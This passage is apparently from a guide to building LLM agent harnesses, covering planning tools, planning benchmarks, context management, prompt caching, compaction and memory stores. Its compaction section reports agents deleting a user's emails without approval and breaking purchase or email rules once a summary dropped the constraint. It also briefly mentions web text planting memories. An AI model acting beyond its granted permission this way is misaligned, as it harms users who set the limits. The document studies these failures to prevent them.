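### How harnesses handle plans

To-do tools like `update_plan` have become a convention. Barbaste and colleagues note that LangChain, in its Deep Agents harness, independently arrived at several practices they had found elsewhere, including a to-do tool for planning. As the model works, it rewrites the list, and each new version is added to the history, which keeps recent text about the goal in the model's context. A plan file serves the same purpose but is stored on disk, so it can remain available after the conversation ends. Some harnesses also add reminders of the plan to the context at intervals.

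In a read-only planning mode, the model still writes the plan, but the harness prevents it from making changes while it plans. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, lets the model read and search files but not edit them until the user approves its plan. Similarly, the meal assistant could be allowed to look up recipes but not to order until the user has agreed to the menu.

A planning module, in the engineering sense, is a replaceable part that takes in a problem and returns a plan. A classical planner fits this definition, but the to-do tool and the planning mode do not. The to-do tool stores and displays a plan, and the planning mode is a permission setting. Code that controls the order of the steps is also a separate part, but it carries out plans that the model writes. Many agents make little use of such code. Seven of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut studied rely mainly on a step-by-step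 ReAct loop.

Storage alone may add little ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, told models to record their search in four files: states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. Seven of the eight models that could use this set-up were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

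A possible reason comes from their statistical analysis, in which two separate abilities fit the results better than one general planning ability. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what each would change, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is working out which states the agent can ever reach and what it must pass through on the way, which hardly improved. A file can record dead ends, but the model still has to recognize them. They tested small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of the files.

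### What models can plan

Before 2025, researchers had good reason to doubt that models could plan at all. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems whose solutions a program can check. Many come from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of labelled blocks one block at a time. Models often wrote plausible plans that broke the rules, and they did even worse when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects. The researchers concluded that models were retrieving something like a familiar plan without tracking how each action changed the situation. They recommended that models propose plans and reliable external programs check them. Sypherd and Belle's advice from this period was to write the plan by hand if the task is always the same, or to attach an external planner.

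Newer models have overturned the general claim. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools and had to write out the entire plan, which a validator then checked. A second version of the problems replaced every name with a random string. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results from a 2026 revision of the paper.

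| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks and had 30 minutes per problem. Renaming doesn't affect it, because it never uses what names mean. With renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer.

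Training data could explain part of Gemini's success. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) warns that test domains quickly end up in training data, and Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names. But it lost only seven solutions in total across the four domains it never recognized, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

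Older models depend much more on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the predicates and actions in 40 Blocksworld problems without changing their logic or shortest solutions. The share of problems for which Qwen 2.5-72B produced a valid plan fell from 67.5% to 40%. Builders who use a smaller or older model may therefore benefit from giving their tools and data fields meaningful names.

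Some models now find efficient plans as well as valid ones. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas two classical planners had difficulty at around 25. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, ran the comparison and gave the planner that guarantees shortest plans only 60 seconds per problem. Gemini's plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary when each tower held two of the blocks Gemini needed, because it could no longer deal with the towers one by one.

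Whether an agent still benefits from a classical planner depends on its model. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four sets of PlanBench problems, and it solved 7% to 49% of each set alone and 90% to 100% with a planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% or more of each set alone, and the planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's low scores are hard to reconcile with those of Corrêa and colleagues, who found that the older GPT-5 solved more than half of a much harder set. The gap may be due to how much each model reasoned before answering, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking the two suppliers.

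The planner also did not clearly improve GPT-5.4's results on everyday problems, such as finding a meeting time that suits several people. These problems involve satisfying several constraints at once more than ordering a long sequence of actions, and the meal request is similar. When a problem has a formal description, a classical planner still needs far less computation and can solve some problems in seconds on one processor core.

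### Planning ahead or acting step by step

The competition problems give the model a complete and accurate description at the start, but an agent usually has to gather information as it works. The ability to write a long plan therefore doesn't determine how often the agent should write one.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 50 problems. In one, the model wrote a whole plan from the description, and in the other, an agent used tools to inspect or change the current state. The best whole-plan set-up, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 77.5% of the solvable problems, while the best agent, also using GPT-4o, solved 40%. Even with the simplest prompt for a whole plan, GPT-4o solved 57.5%.

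The environment did not cause this gap, since any agent could have read the full description, written a plan and carried it out within its limit on calls. Instead, the agents committed to actions early and inspected the state before only 7.3% of the actions that changed it. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered success for three of the four models.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. They also ended a run at the first impossible action, which removes the main benefit of acting step by step: the agent can try something else when an action fails, as the meal assistant did when the shop refused its order.

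Results from more recent models are less one-sided. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no written plan, agents with a plan in their context, and agents whose code enforced a plan. Each enforced plan followed one of four patterns: a fixed list, a list revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a search that carries out several plans and picks the best outcome. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the best of the four patterns in the last column.

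| Tasks | No plan | Plan in context | Plan enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (hierarchy) |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% (search) |

A plan in the context made little difference and sometimes coincided with worse results. The gains from enforcing a plan look large, but much of the advantage of search could come from retrying, because search gets several attempts at each task and the other conditions get one. On ALFWorld, the hierarchy alone reached 84.0%, and allowing up to three retries raised that to 96.3%.

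Revising the plan did not always help. Switching from a fixed list to a revised one raised DeepSeek's score on ALFWorld from 55.6% to 63.3% but lowered Qwen3.6's score on the software problems from 30.3% to 23.9%. The models were also poor at choosing between the patterns. When DeepSeek picked one for each ALFWorld task, it succeeded 72.1% of the time, well below its rate when it used search for every task.

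How often an agent plans also affects its performance. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never, in two game-like environments. An intermediate interval worked best in both, but the best interval differed between tasks, so a builder has to find it by testing. Replanning often can make an agent switch between subgoals and retrace its steps, while an agent that never plans lacks direction.

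### How finely to split a task

Task decomposition means breaking a request into parts that the model can handle reliably. In the meal request, finding a recipe can be split further into retrieving suitable recipes and choosing between them.

Splitting a task too finely can make the results worse. Sypherd and Belle cite earlier research in which putting several tasks into one prompt improved the results on each of them and used less context overall. A likely reason is that every split requires passing information from one call to the next. If one call retrieves recipes and another chooses one, both need information about any allergies. Sypherd and Belle suggest starting with the smallest parts and combining them as long as test results don't get worse.

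The number of steps an agent completes is a poor guide to the right size for a plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's revised lists had about four steps, and the agent completed all of them but succeeded at only 63.3% of the tasks. With DeepSeek's hierarchies, which had about 13 steps, the agent finished the whole plan only 37% of the time but succeeded at 84.0% of the tasks. A short plan can be easy to complete because it leaves out something the task requires.

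Adding steps to a plan can also make an agent perform worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) added a step to a coding agent's plan that told it to run the project's existing tests first. This is good practice, but DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems with it, probably because the long test output drew the agent away from the bug and into setting up the test environment.

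### Keeping to a plan and dropping it

Nothing forces an agent to follow a plan in its context, and agents often depart from it. Oota and colleagues checked whether agents carried out their declared steps in order, allowing for other actions in between. On ALFWorld, the three models did so in 37–50% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 5–21% when it had six or seven. The exact figures are uncertain because two people who checked a sample by hand agreed only modestly with each other, and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

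Liu and colleagues measured adherence in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, whose developers give it a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. Their score combines three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- **Order** is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either planned or performed, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

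The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops scores 2/4 for coverage, 2/4 for order and 4/4 for fidelity, so its overall score is about 0.63.

All four models solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed a similar routine anyway, and large for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four. Models could do worse with an incomplete plan than with none, although DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect, because changes to its plan often led it to produce malformed tool calls.

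Following a plan closely isn't always good. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, which sensibly saved a step. Each model also had between 4 and 16 problems that it consistently solved only without a plan. Liu and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the agent had followed the plan's instruction to write a test reproducing the bug, but the test was faulty and the agent spent the rest of the run trying to make it pass.

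Paglieri and colleagues propose that an agent should replan when the expected improvement from a new plan outweighs the added tokens, delay and instability. An agent can't calculate this directly, so they trained a small model by trial and error to decide when to replan. A builder who can't train a model can have the agent replan after specific events, such as a step that fails twice in the same way or a result that contradicts an assumption in the plan. Sypherd and Belle recommend checking the result of every step, since a model often can't tell beforehand whether a step will work.

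The hardest case is a goal that no plan can reach. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable problems, and their systems recognized them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. They gave up on a solvable problem only once in 1,440 attempts. The models were old, but their bias towards continuing is a reason to set a limit outside the model. Without one, a meal assistant with the same bias will keep searching for recipes even if the shop has run out of everything the user could eat.

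## Short-term memory: what the model is shown at each step

In the standard description, short-term memory is the context, the text that the harness sends to the model with each call. A meal assistant that keeps searching for recipes adds every failed search to this text. The builder decides what goes into the context and what to remove when it grows too long. Guo and colleagues call this work context engineering, which means choosing what information enters the context window, when, and in what form.

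### What goes into the context

Several kinds of text compete for the same space:

- Instructions from the developer and the user. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi's system prompt runs to only 30 or 40 lines, while Claude Code assembles its prompt from more than a dozen named sections. Gemini CLI also merges instruction files from three places, including the project folder.
- Tool definitions, which take up room whether or not the model uses the tools, unless the harness loads them on demand.
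- The history of the task, including the user's messages and the model's own messages and tool calls.
- Tool results. If a recipe search returns 200 dishes at 150 tokens each, that one result takes up 30,000 tokens.
- Retrieved text, such as a document or the note about the nut allergy that the harness fetched from long-term storage.

Instructions and tool definitions stay much the same throughout a task. Most of the growth comes from the history and the tool results.

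### The cost of keeping everything

The earlier formula for token growth covered only the history. If the context also has a fixed part of *s* tokens and each step adds *k*, the *n*th call sends *s* + *k*(*n* − 1) tokens, and the first *n* calls send a total of *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *s* = 5,000, *k* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the fixed part accounts for 250,000 tokens and the growing part for 2,450,000, for a total of 2.7 million. At the standard price given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), $10 per million input tokens, the input would cost $27 without caching. The last call sends only 103,000 tokens, so the task becomes expensive long before it fills a 200,000-token window.

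Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, who named this growth the "token snowball effect" and found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. An agent that is making no progress tends to take more of the late steps, which use the most resources.

Long prompts also slow the agent down. Epoch AI, a research group, found that response time rose with the square of the prompt's length for the GPT models it tested, but almost in proportion to length for the Claude models.

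### Prompt caching and why it discourages editing

Prompt caching, which reuses the computation for text that matches the start of an earlier prompt, lowers the price considerably. On Anthropic's mid-2026 price list, writing text to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times.

In the example above, the 50 calls contain only 103,000 different tokens. The provider charges the higher price for each of these once, and the lower price for the other 2,597,000 repeated tokens. The total is equivalent to about 388,000 tokens at the normal price, or a seventh of the cost without caching. The discount is larger for some newer models. Gloo, which resells access to Claude models, lists a reading price of 2.5% of the normal price for Claude Fable 5.1.

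These savings last only until the cache expires. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes run from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute to send the next request. If the meal assistant asks the user to choose a recipe and the user replies after ten minutes, the developer has to pay for the whole history again. A one-hour cache avoids this, but writing to it costs twice the normal price. OpenAI's default is 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models.

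They also depend on earlier text staying unchanged. Anthropic's cache covers the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, so adding one tool mid-task changes the start of the prompt and invalidates the cache for everything after it.

Deleting old text can therefore cost more than keeping it. Suppose that just before the fiftieth call, the harness deletes a 2,000-token search result from near the start of the history. About 92,000 later tokens no longer match the cache. Writing them to the cache again adds the cost of 106,000 tokens at the normal price, while the deletion saves the equivalent of only 200 tokens per call, so recovering the cost would take more than 500 further calls. Clearing 80,000 tokens at once would recover its cost within three calls, because it saves much more on each call and leaves much less text to write again.

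Several harnesses arrange their prompts around this constraint. Barbaste and colleagues found that both Claude Code and OpenHands put unchanging text before a fixed boundary and changing text after it. Hermes includes the date in its prompt but not the time, which would make each new prompt different. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface similarly places changeable instructions after the cached text.

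### Accuracy as the context fills

A long context can also make the model less accurate, an effect known as context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks of constant difficulty, changing only the length of the input. In the main task, the model had to answer a question using a sentence hidden in a collection of essays or papers. The study used eight input lengths and placed the sentence in 11 positions.

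Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Adding a single distractor, a sentence on the same subject that did not answer the question, also reduced accuracy. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. An agent's history naturally contains distractors, such as recipes that the user has already rejected.

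Newer models do much better on MRCR, a demanding retrieval test in which the model must find one particular instance among the similar requests that fill a conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens and GPT-5.4 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. In September, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in that same range.

However, finding a passage is easier than continuing a long task sensibly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on difficult questions that could take dozens of searches. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 turns. Accuracy dropped sharply in longer runs, and the models increasingly gave up or returned uncertain, incorrect answers long before their context windows were full.

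Hard questions require longer searches, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that length caused the failures. But the models also gave up on questions they usually answered correctly in other attempts. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed searches were generally more likely to end with the model giving up. Instructing the models to keep searching hardly helped. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or guessed in 58.2% of its runs without the instruction and 57.8% with it. The record of failure in the context seems to have influenced the models more than the instruction did.

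*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports 2025 research in which web agents succeeded at 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they were part of a longer history. The context still contained the necessary information. Those models are now old, and the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

A larger window can still help, even when the agent has other ways to preserve information. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 long tasks. Both versions could save files and compact their history. The larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and still led by 4.4 after twelve. A builder who removes text to avoid context rot therefore also risks removing something useful.

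### Removing text without rewriting it

The crudest remedy is truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages when the context reaches a limit. This needs no extra call to the model, but a message's age is a poor guide to its importance. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, that message will be among the first dropped.

A more careful harness keeps long results out of the context from the start. It writes each long result in full to a file and gives the model a short extract with the file's location. For the search that returned 200 recipes, the model might receive the first five, the total number and a file name, which could take up 1,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The model can then search the file for dishes without tortillas. But it may never open the file, so the extract has to show what else is there.

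The harness can also clear results that the model has already used. It removes the recipes a search returned but keeps the record that the search took place. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can optionally do this. It always keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and clears older output only if that would free more than 20,000 tokens. A minimum makes sense because clearing results breaks the cache, which isn't worthwhile for a small deletion.

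### Summarizing at a threshold

Compaction replaces part of the history with a summary, usually written by a model. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied do this when the context reaches a threshold. Claude Code first replaces images with markers and groups the messages by round. It then calls the model to write a summary, marks where the old history ended, and restores up to five files that the work may still need.

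The table shows the rules for six of the seven. The seventh, Codex, has a configurable token limit and can produce the summary on the user's machine or on OpenAI's servers.

| Harness | When it summarizes | What it keeps or restores alongside the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Within 13,000 tokens of the usable window | Up to five files, within 50,000 tokens |
| Gemini CLI | At 50% of the model's limit | The most recent 30% of the history |
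| Mistral Vibe | At a set threshold, or when a turn overflows the window | Earlier messages from the user |
| Hermes | At about half the window, with a minimum of 64,000 tokens | The first three messages and a recent portion |
| Pi | With 16,384 tokens left | The most recent 20,000 tokens |
| OpenCode | When only the space reserved for output is left | The last two user turns |

With a window of 200,000 tokens, a threshold of 50% would trigger a summary at 100,000 tokens, whereas Pi would trigger one at about 184,000. Summarizing early keeps the context short, but a long task then requires more summaries, and each one can lose information.

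The harnesses also differ in what they do with an earlier summary. Pi and OpenCode give it to the model along with the newer history and ask for an updated version. OpenCode requires fixed headings for the objective, important details, state of the work, next move and relevant files. In the meal assistant, the allergy would be kept only if the model included it under "important details".

Xia and colleagues compared several remedies on their search questions. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions.

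| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarize at a length threshold | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| At a threshold, clear all tool results except the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep tool results from the latest three turns only | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Keep those results, and summarize at a threshold | 62.9% | 60.2% |

Every method beat keeping everything, and simple clearing did about as well as summarizing. Much of the improvement came from longer searches. On the hardest set of questions, Qwen3.5 made an average of 21.7 tool calls when it kept everything and 57.7 when it summarized at a length threshold. With summarizing, it almost stopped giving up, but 38% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because they reached the 100-turn limit.

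A builder could instead use those extra calls to run the plain agent several times on each question. Xia and colleagues also tested this, discarding the runs that ended in doubt and choosing among the remaining answers. On the question sets where models gave up less often, it matched or beat the context remedies with the same number of tool calls. Like tree search, it suits questions with a single answer better than tasks such as placing an order.

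### What a summary can lose

Suppose the user tells the meal assistant about the nut allergy at the start of a conversation and then plans a week of dinners. After dozens of searches, the harness compacts the history to this:

> The user is planning seven dinners and has rice, beans and tomatoes. Monday to Wednesday are settled, and the ingredients have been ordered. The next step is to find a noodle dish for Thursday.

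The summary is accurate, and the assistant can continue from it without any sign of trouble. But the summary omits the peanut allergy, so nothing in the context rules out ordering peanut noodles. The model wrote the summary to help the work continue, and the allergy wasn't one of the remaining tasks.

This has happened with real instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that the agent OpenClaw deleted her emails after she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to, compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and then prompted the agent to continue without giving it permission to delete.

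The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary preserved the user's condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the condition was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions that ended in deletions.

They then inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations and agent runs to measure how many survived. On average, the methods they tested preserved 17%. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved practically none of the constraints stated at the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material.

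Some of the long histories were separate conversations joined together, which could make an early instruction look like part of a finished topic. But even in a set of real coding tasks that had not been joined together, no method preserved more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Constraints survived summarization slightly more often when the user marked them as important, repeated them, or stated them late in the conversation. With the best methods, about 90% survived in agent runs of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer survived in runs of 100,000. This is an argument for summarizing early, although the study measured the loss from one summary at a time, not the cumulative loss over several.

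*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the missing rule causes the violation. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 limit on purchases, followed by a request that would break it. The models never broke a rule when they had the full history. After compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

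Chen then edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. A builder who uses a cheaper model for compaction should therefore test its summaries separately.

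Chen used deliberately short summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. Shortening them further, from 300 words to 15, raised violations from 7% to 28%. The losses were concentrated in rules specific to one organization or user, such as a user's nut allergy, which a model can't learn about in training. Models still mostly refused to reveal private data or delete a production database after the rule had disappeared, because their training had taught them to refuse.

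### Keeping rules and details outside the summary

Since the loss occurs when a model rewrites the history, the harness can keep important text out of the rewriting. Chen found that compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness kept intact. When the same rule was in a user's message, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. Copying the rules back into the context after each compaction also reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

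That works for rules the developer knows in advance, but a user can mention an allergy at any point in a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, pick out any lasting constraint and add it to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. Over 90% of constraints survived, and when the main model had to choose between obeying and breaking a constraint, it obeyed in 93–96% of cases. With the summary alone, it had obeyed in about 54%, little better than guessing.

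A list of constraints doesn't preserve other details of the work, such as why an earlier attempt failed. OpenAI gives this as the reason for an experimental Codex feature, released with GPT-6 Astra, that replaces repeated summaries with notes. The model keeps notes as it works, takes them into a new context window when the old one fills up, and can search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) describes another experimental mode, in which the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left and the model can open a new window with no summary.

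A bad summary does less harm if the original text stays available. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a workplace agent, describes a simple version, in which the harness compacts the context when it fills 80% of the window and saves the old context as a file the agent can reopen. Hermes similarly closes the old session and links it to a new one, so the full history remains searchable. But something in the current context still has to prompt the model to search. After compaction, a meal assistant might search for the price of limes because its task calls for it, but nothing would prompt it to search for an allergy that its context no longer mentions.

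A model can also fail to follow a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's condition immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. A nut check in ordinary code doesn't depend on the context, provided the harness stores the allergy somewhere the code can read it.

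## Long-term memory: what is kept, by whom and for how long

If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the meal assistant can take it into account in June only if the allergy was stored outside the context and is put back into it. Long-term memory is usually described as a vector store, a database that the agent searches for text similar in meaning to the current request.

### Searching by meaning

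A vector store keeps each note together with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's text. The model that produces embeddings gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When a request comes in, the software computes its embedding and returns the notes whose embeddings are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

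Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves text and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. The text can come from a recipe book, a company's documents or notes about a user, and the method is the same. Sypherd and Belle describe two ways to trigger retrieval. The harness can search automatically with each request, or the model can search through a tool call. An automatic search runs even if the model fails to detect that it needs more information. A model that searches for itself can reword the query and try again.

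Similarity ignores a note's age and how much it matters. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues about simulated characters in a virtual town, ranks memories by three scores instead:

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the memory when storing it.
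- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

The software rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the available memories, then adds them. Suppose a user asks for a noodle dish, and the meal assistant has three notes. The table shows each raw value with the rescaled value in brackets.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
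|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the garlic noodles (retrieved 48 hours ago) | 0.79 (1.00) | 4 (0.29) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.29 |
| Bought rice noodles (120 hours ago) | 0.55 (0.69) | 2 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.80) | 1.49 |
| Allergic to nuts (720 hours ago) | 0.03 (0.00) | 9 (1.00) | 0.30 (0.00) | 1.00 |

A harness that retrieves only two notes would leave out the allergy. Doubling the weight on importance would move the allergy note up to second place, but other requests would need different weights. A note that isn't retrieved also has a lower recency score next time. That suits fictional characters, who can forget things as people do, but a fact that must always apply is safer in text that the harness includes in every call.

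### The decisions behind the memory box

A ranking rule determines only which stored notes reach the model. The builder must make several other decisions, and the box labelled "memory" shows none of them.

| Decision | Some options for the meal assistant |
|---|---|
| What to write | A few facts about the user, every recipe they liked, or whole conversations |
| Who writes it | The user, the main model, a second model that reads finished conversations, or ordinary code |
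| Who reviews it | Nobody, the user, or a developer |
| When the model reads it | In every call, at the start of a session, or only after a search |
| How to correct it | Overwrite the old note, add a newer one, or mark the old one as out of date |
| When to delete it | After a set date, after long disuse, or when the user asks |

### What is worth storing

Sypherd and Belle offer three tests for the first decision. Information should be independent, meaning that it makes sense without the details of one particular request. It should be relevant to something constant, such as the user, the task or the environment. And it should remain applicable in the long term. They apply the tests to their pescetarian meal assistant:

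| Information | Independent | Relevant to something constant | Applicable long-term | Store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is allergic to nuts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user has rice, beans and tomatoes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Poultry is no longer available | Yes | No | No | No |
| Corn is no longer available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Poultry fails because this user never eats it. The corn passes all three tests, but the shop may restock it next week, and the assistant would then keep avoiding corn for no reason. The third test is a prediction, made at the time of storage, about how long something will stay true. Sypherd and Belle recommend reviewing stored information when a developer changes the prompts, the tools or the model, but restocking the corn would not trigger such a review.

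One remedy is not to store anything that a tool can easily check. The shop already knows whether it has corn. If checking is slow or expensive, the harness can store the fact with its source and an expiry date:

```
{"fact": "corn is out of stock",
 "source": "reply from shop",
 "recorded": "2026-12-01",
 "expires": "2026-12-03"}
```

An allergy needs a different rule, because a missing allergy note could put the user in hospital, while an outdated one only rules out a few recipes. The builder might therefore let stock notes expire automatically but keep an allergy note until the user says the allergy has gone.

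According to Sypherd and Belle, a common approach is to have a separate model review the conversation and extract what is worth keeping. They warn that a model asked whether there is anything useful to store will probably find something. Its instructions should therefore make clear that storing nothing is acceptable.

### Who writes and who reviews

According to Barbaste and colleagues, the large suppliers' coding agents now differ most in long-term memory. They found four arrangements among the eleven harnesses they examined.

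| Arrangement | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| An agent maintains the memory | Codex | A background process extracts memories from recent sessions, and a sandboxed sub-agent merges them into files |
| A person approves changes | Gemini CLI | A sub-agent reads finished sessions and puts proposed changes in an inbox for the user |
| The model writes directly, within limits | Hermes | The model edits two small files, capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters |
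| An agent recalls memories before each reply | OpenClaw | A memory sub-agent runs just before the main model answers |

The last arrangement is more about reading memory than writing it, so a builder could combine it with any of the others. Gemini CLI already combines two arrangements, since its model can also edit memory files directly. Pi and mini-SWE-agent deliberately keep nothing beyond the record of each session.

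Codex's approach requires the least work from the user, but nobody approves a memory before a later session uses it. Gemini CLI's inbox helps catch mistakes only if the user reads it. A programmer may well check a proposed change to a project's files, but few people would read a weekly list of what their meal assistant has learned. For the allergy, a short confirmation in the conversation would probably work better. Review also makes it harder for an attacker to use text on a web page to plant a memory that affects later sessions.

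Hermes avoids some of these problems by keeping its memory small. Its two files hold at most 3,575 characters, or roughly 900 tokens, so the harness can put both in the prompt without search. It copies them in at the start of a session and leaves that copy unchanged, which keeps the prompt cache valid. A fact saved during the session goes to disk immediately but doesn't enter the memory section of the prompt until the next session.

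### Files and keywords instead of embeddings

None of the eleven harnesses searches code with embeddings. Most search for exact text or file names and automatically load certain instruction files. Aider also builds a ranked map of the functions and classes in a project. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that code suits search without embeddings because it is full of exact names and explicit structure, and because it changes so often that an index of embeddings would soon be out of date. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them by adding embeddings to any of the harnesses.

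Agents also search past conversations by keyword. Hermes ranks them with BM25, a formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. OpenClaw is the exception, because its default memory search combines embeddings with BM25, though only to recall conversations and never to read code. It is also the system least like a coding agent, since it connects a model to messaging channels. A sample of mostly coding agents therefore provides little evidence about what an assistant should do when most of its knowledge is ordinary prose.

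Vector search is easier to justify there, because people describe the same thing in different words. A keyword search for "nut allergy" would miss a note that the user "can't eat cashews or almonds", but an embedding search would probably find it. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) reports strong results from keeping the raw history and searching it with a simple text-matching tool, but acknowledges that this may work less well when no explicit search pattern identifies the information. How much retrieval helps also depends on the material. Barbaste and colleagues cite CodeRAG-Bench, a test of retrieval for programming, in which retrieval brought substantial gains when models had to look things up in documentation but little or none when they already knew enough.

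So an assistant with 50,000 recipes from many authors has good reason to use a vector store, but one with thirty facts about a user may not need to search.

### Instruction files

The most common long-term memory in coding agents is a text file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers write and put in a project. The harness adds it to the context. The file typically describes the project, its tools and its conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. Subfolders can have their own files, and Mistral's Vibe loads a subfolder's instructions only when the model opens a file there.

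*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. Four combinations of agent and model attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a model-generated file or, on the new tasks only, with the developers' file.

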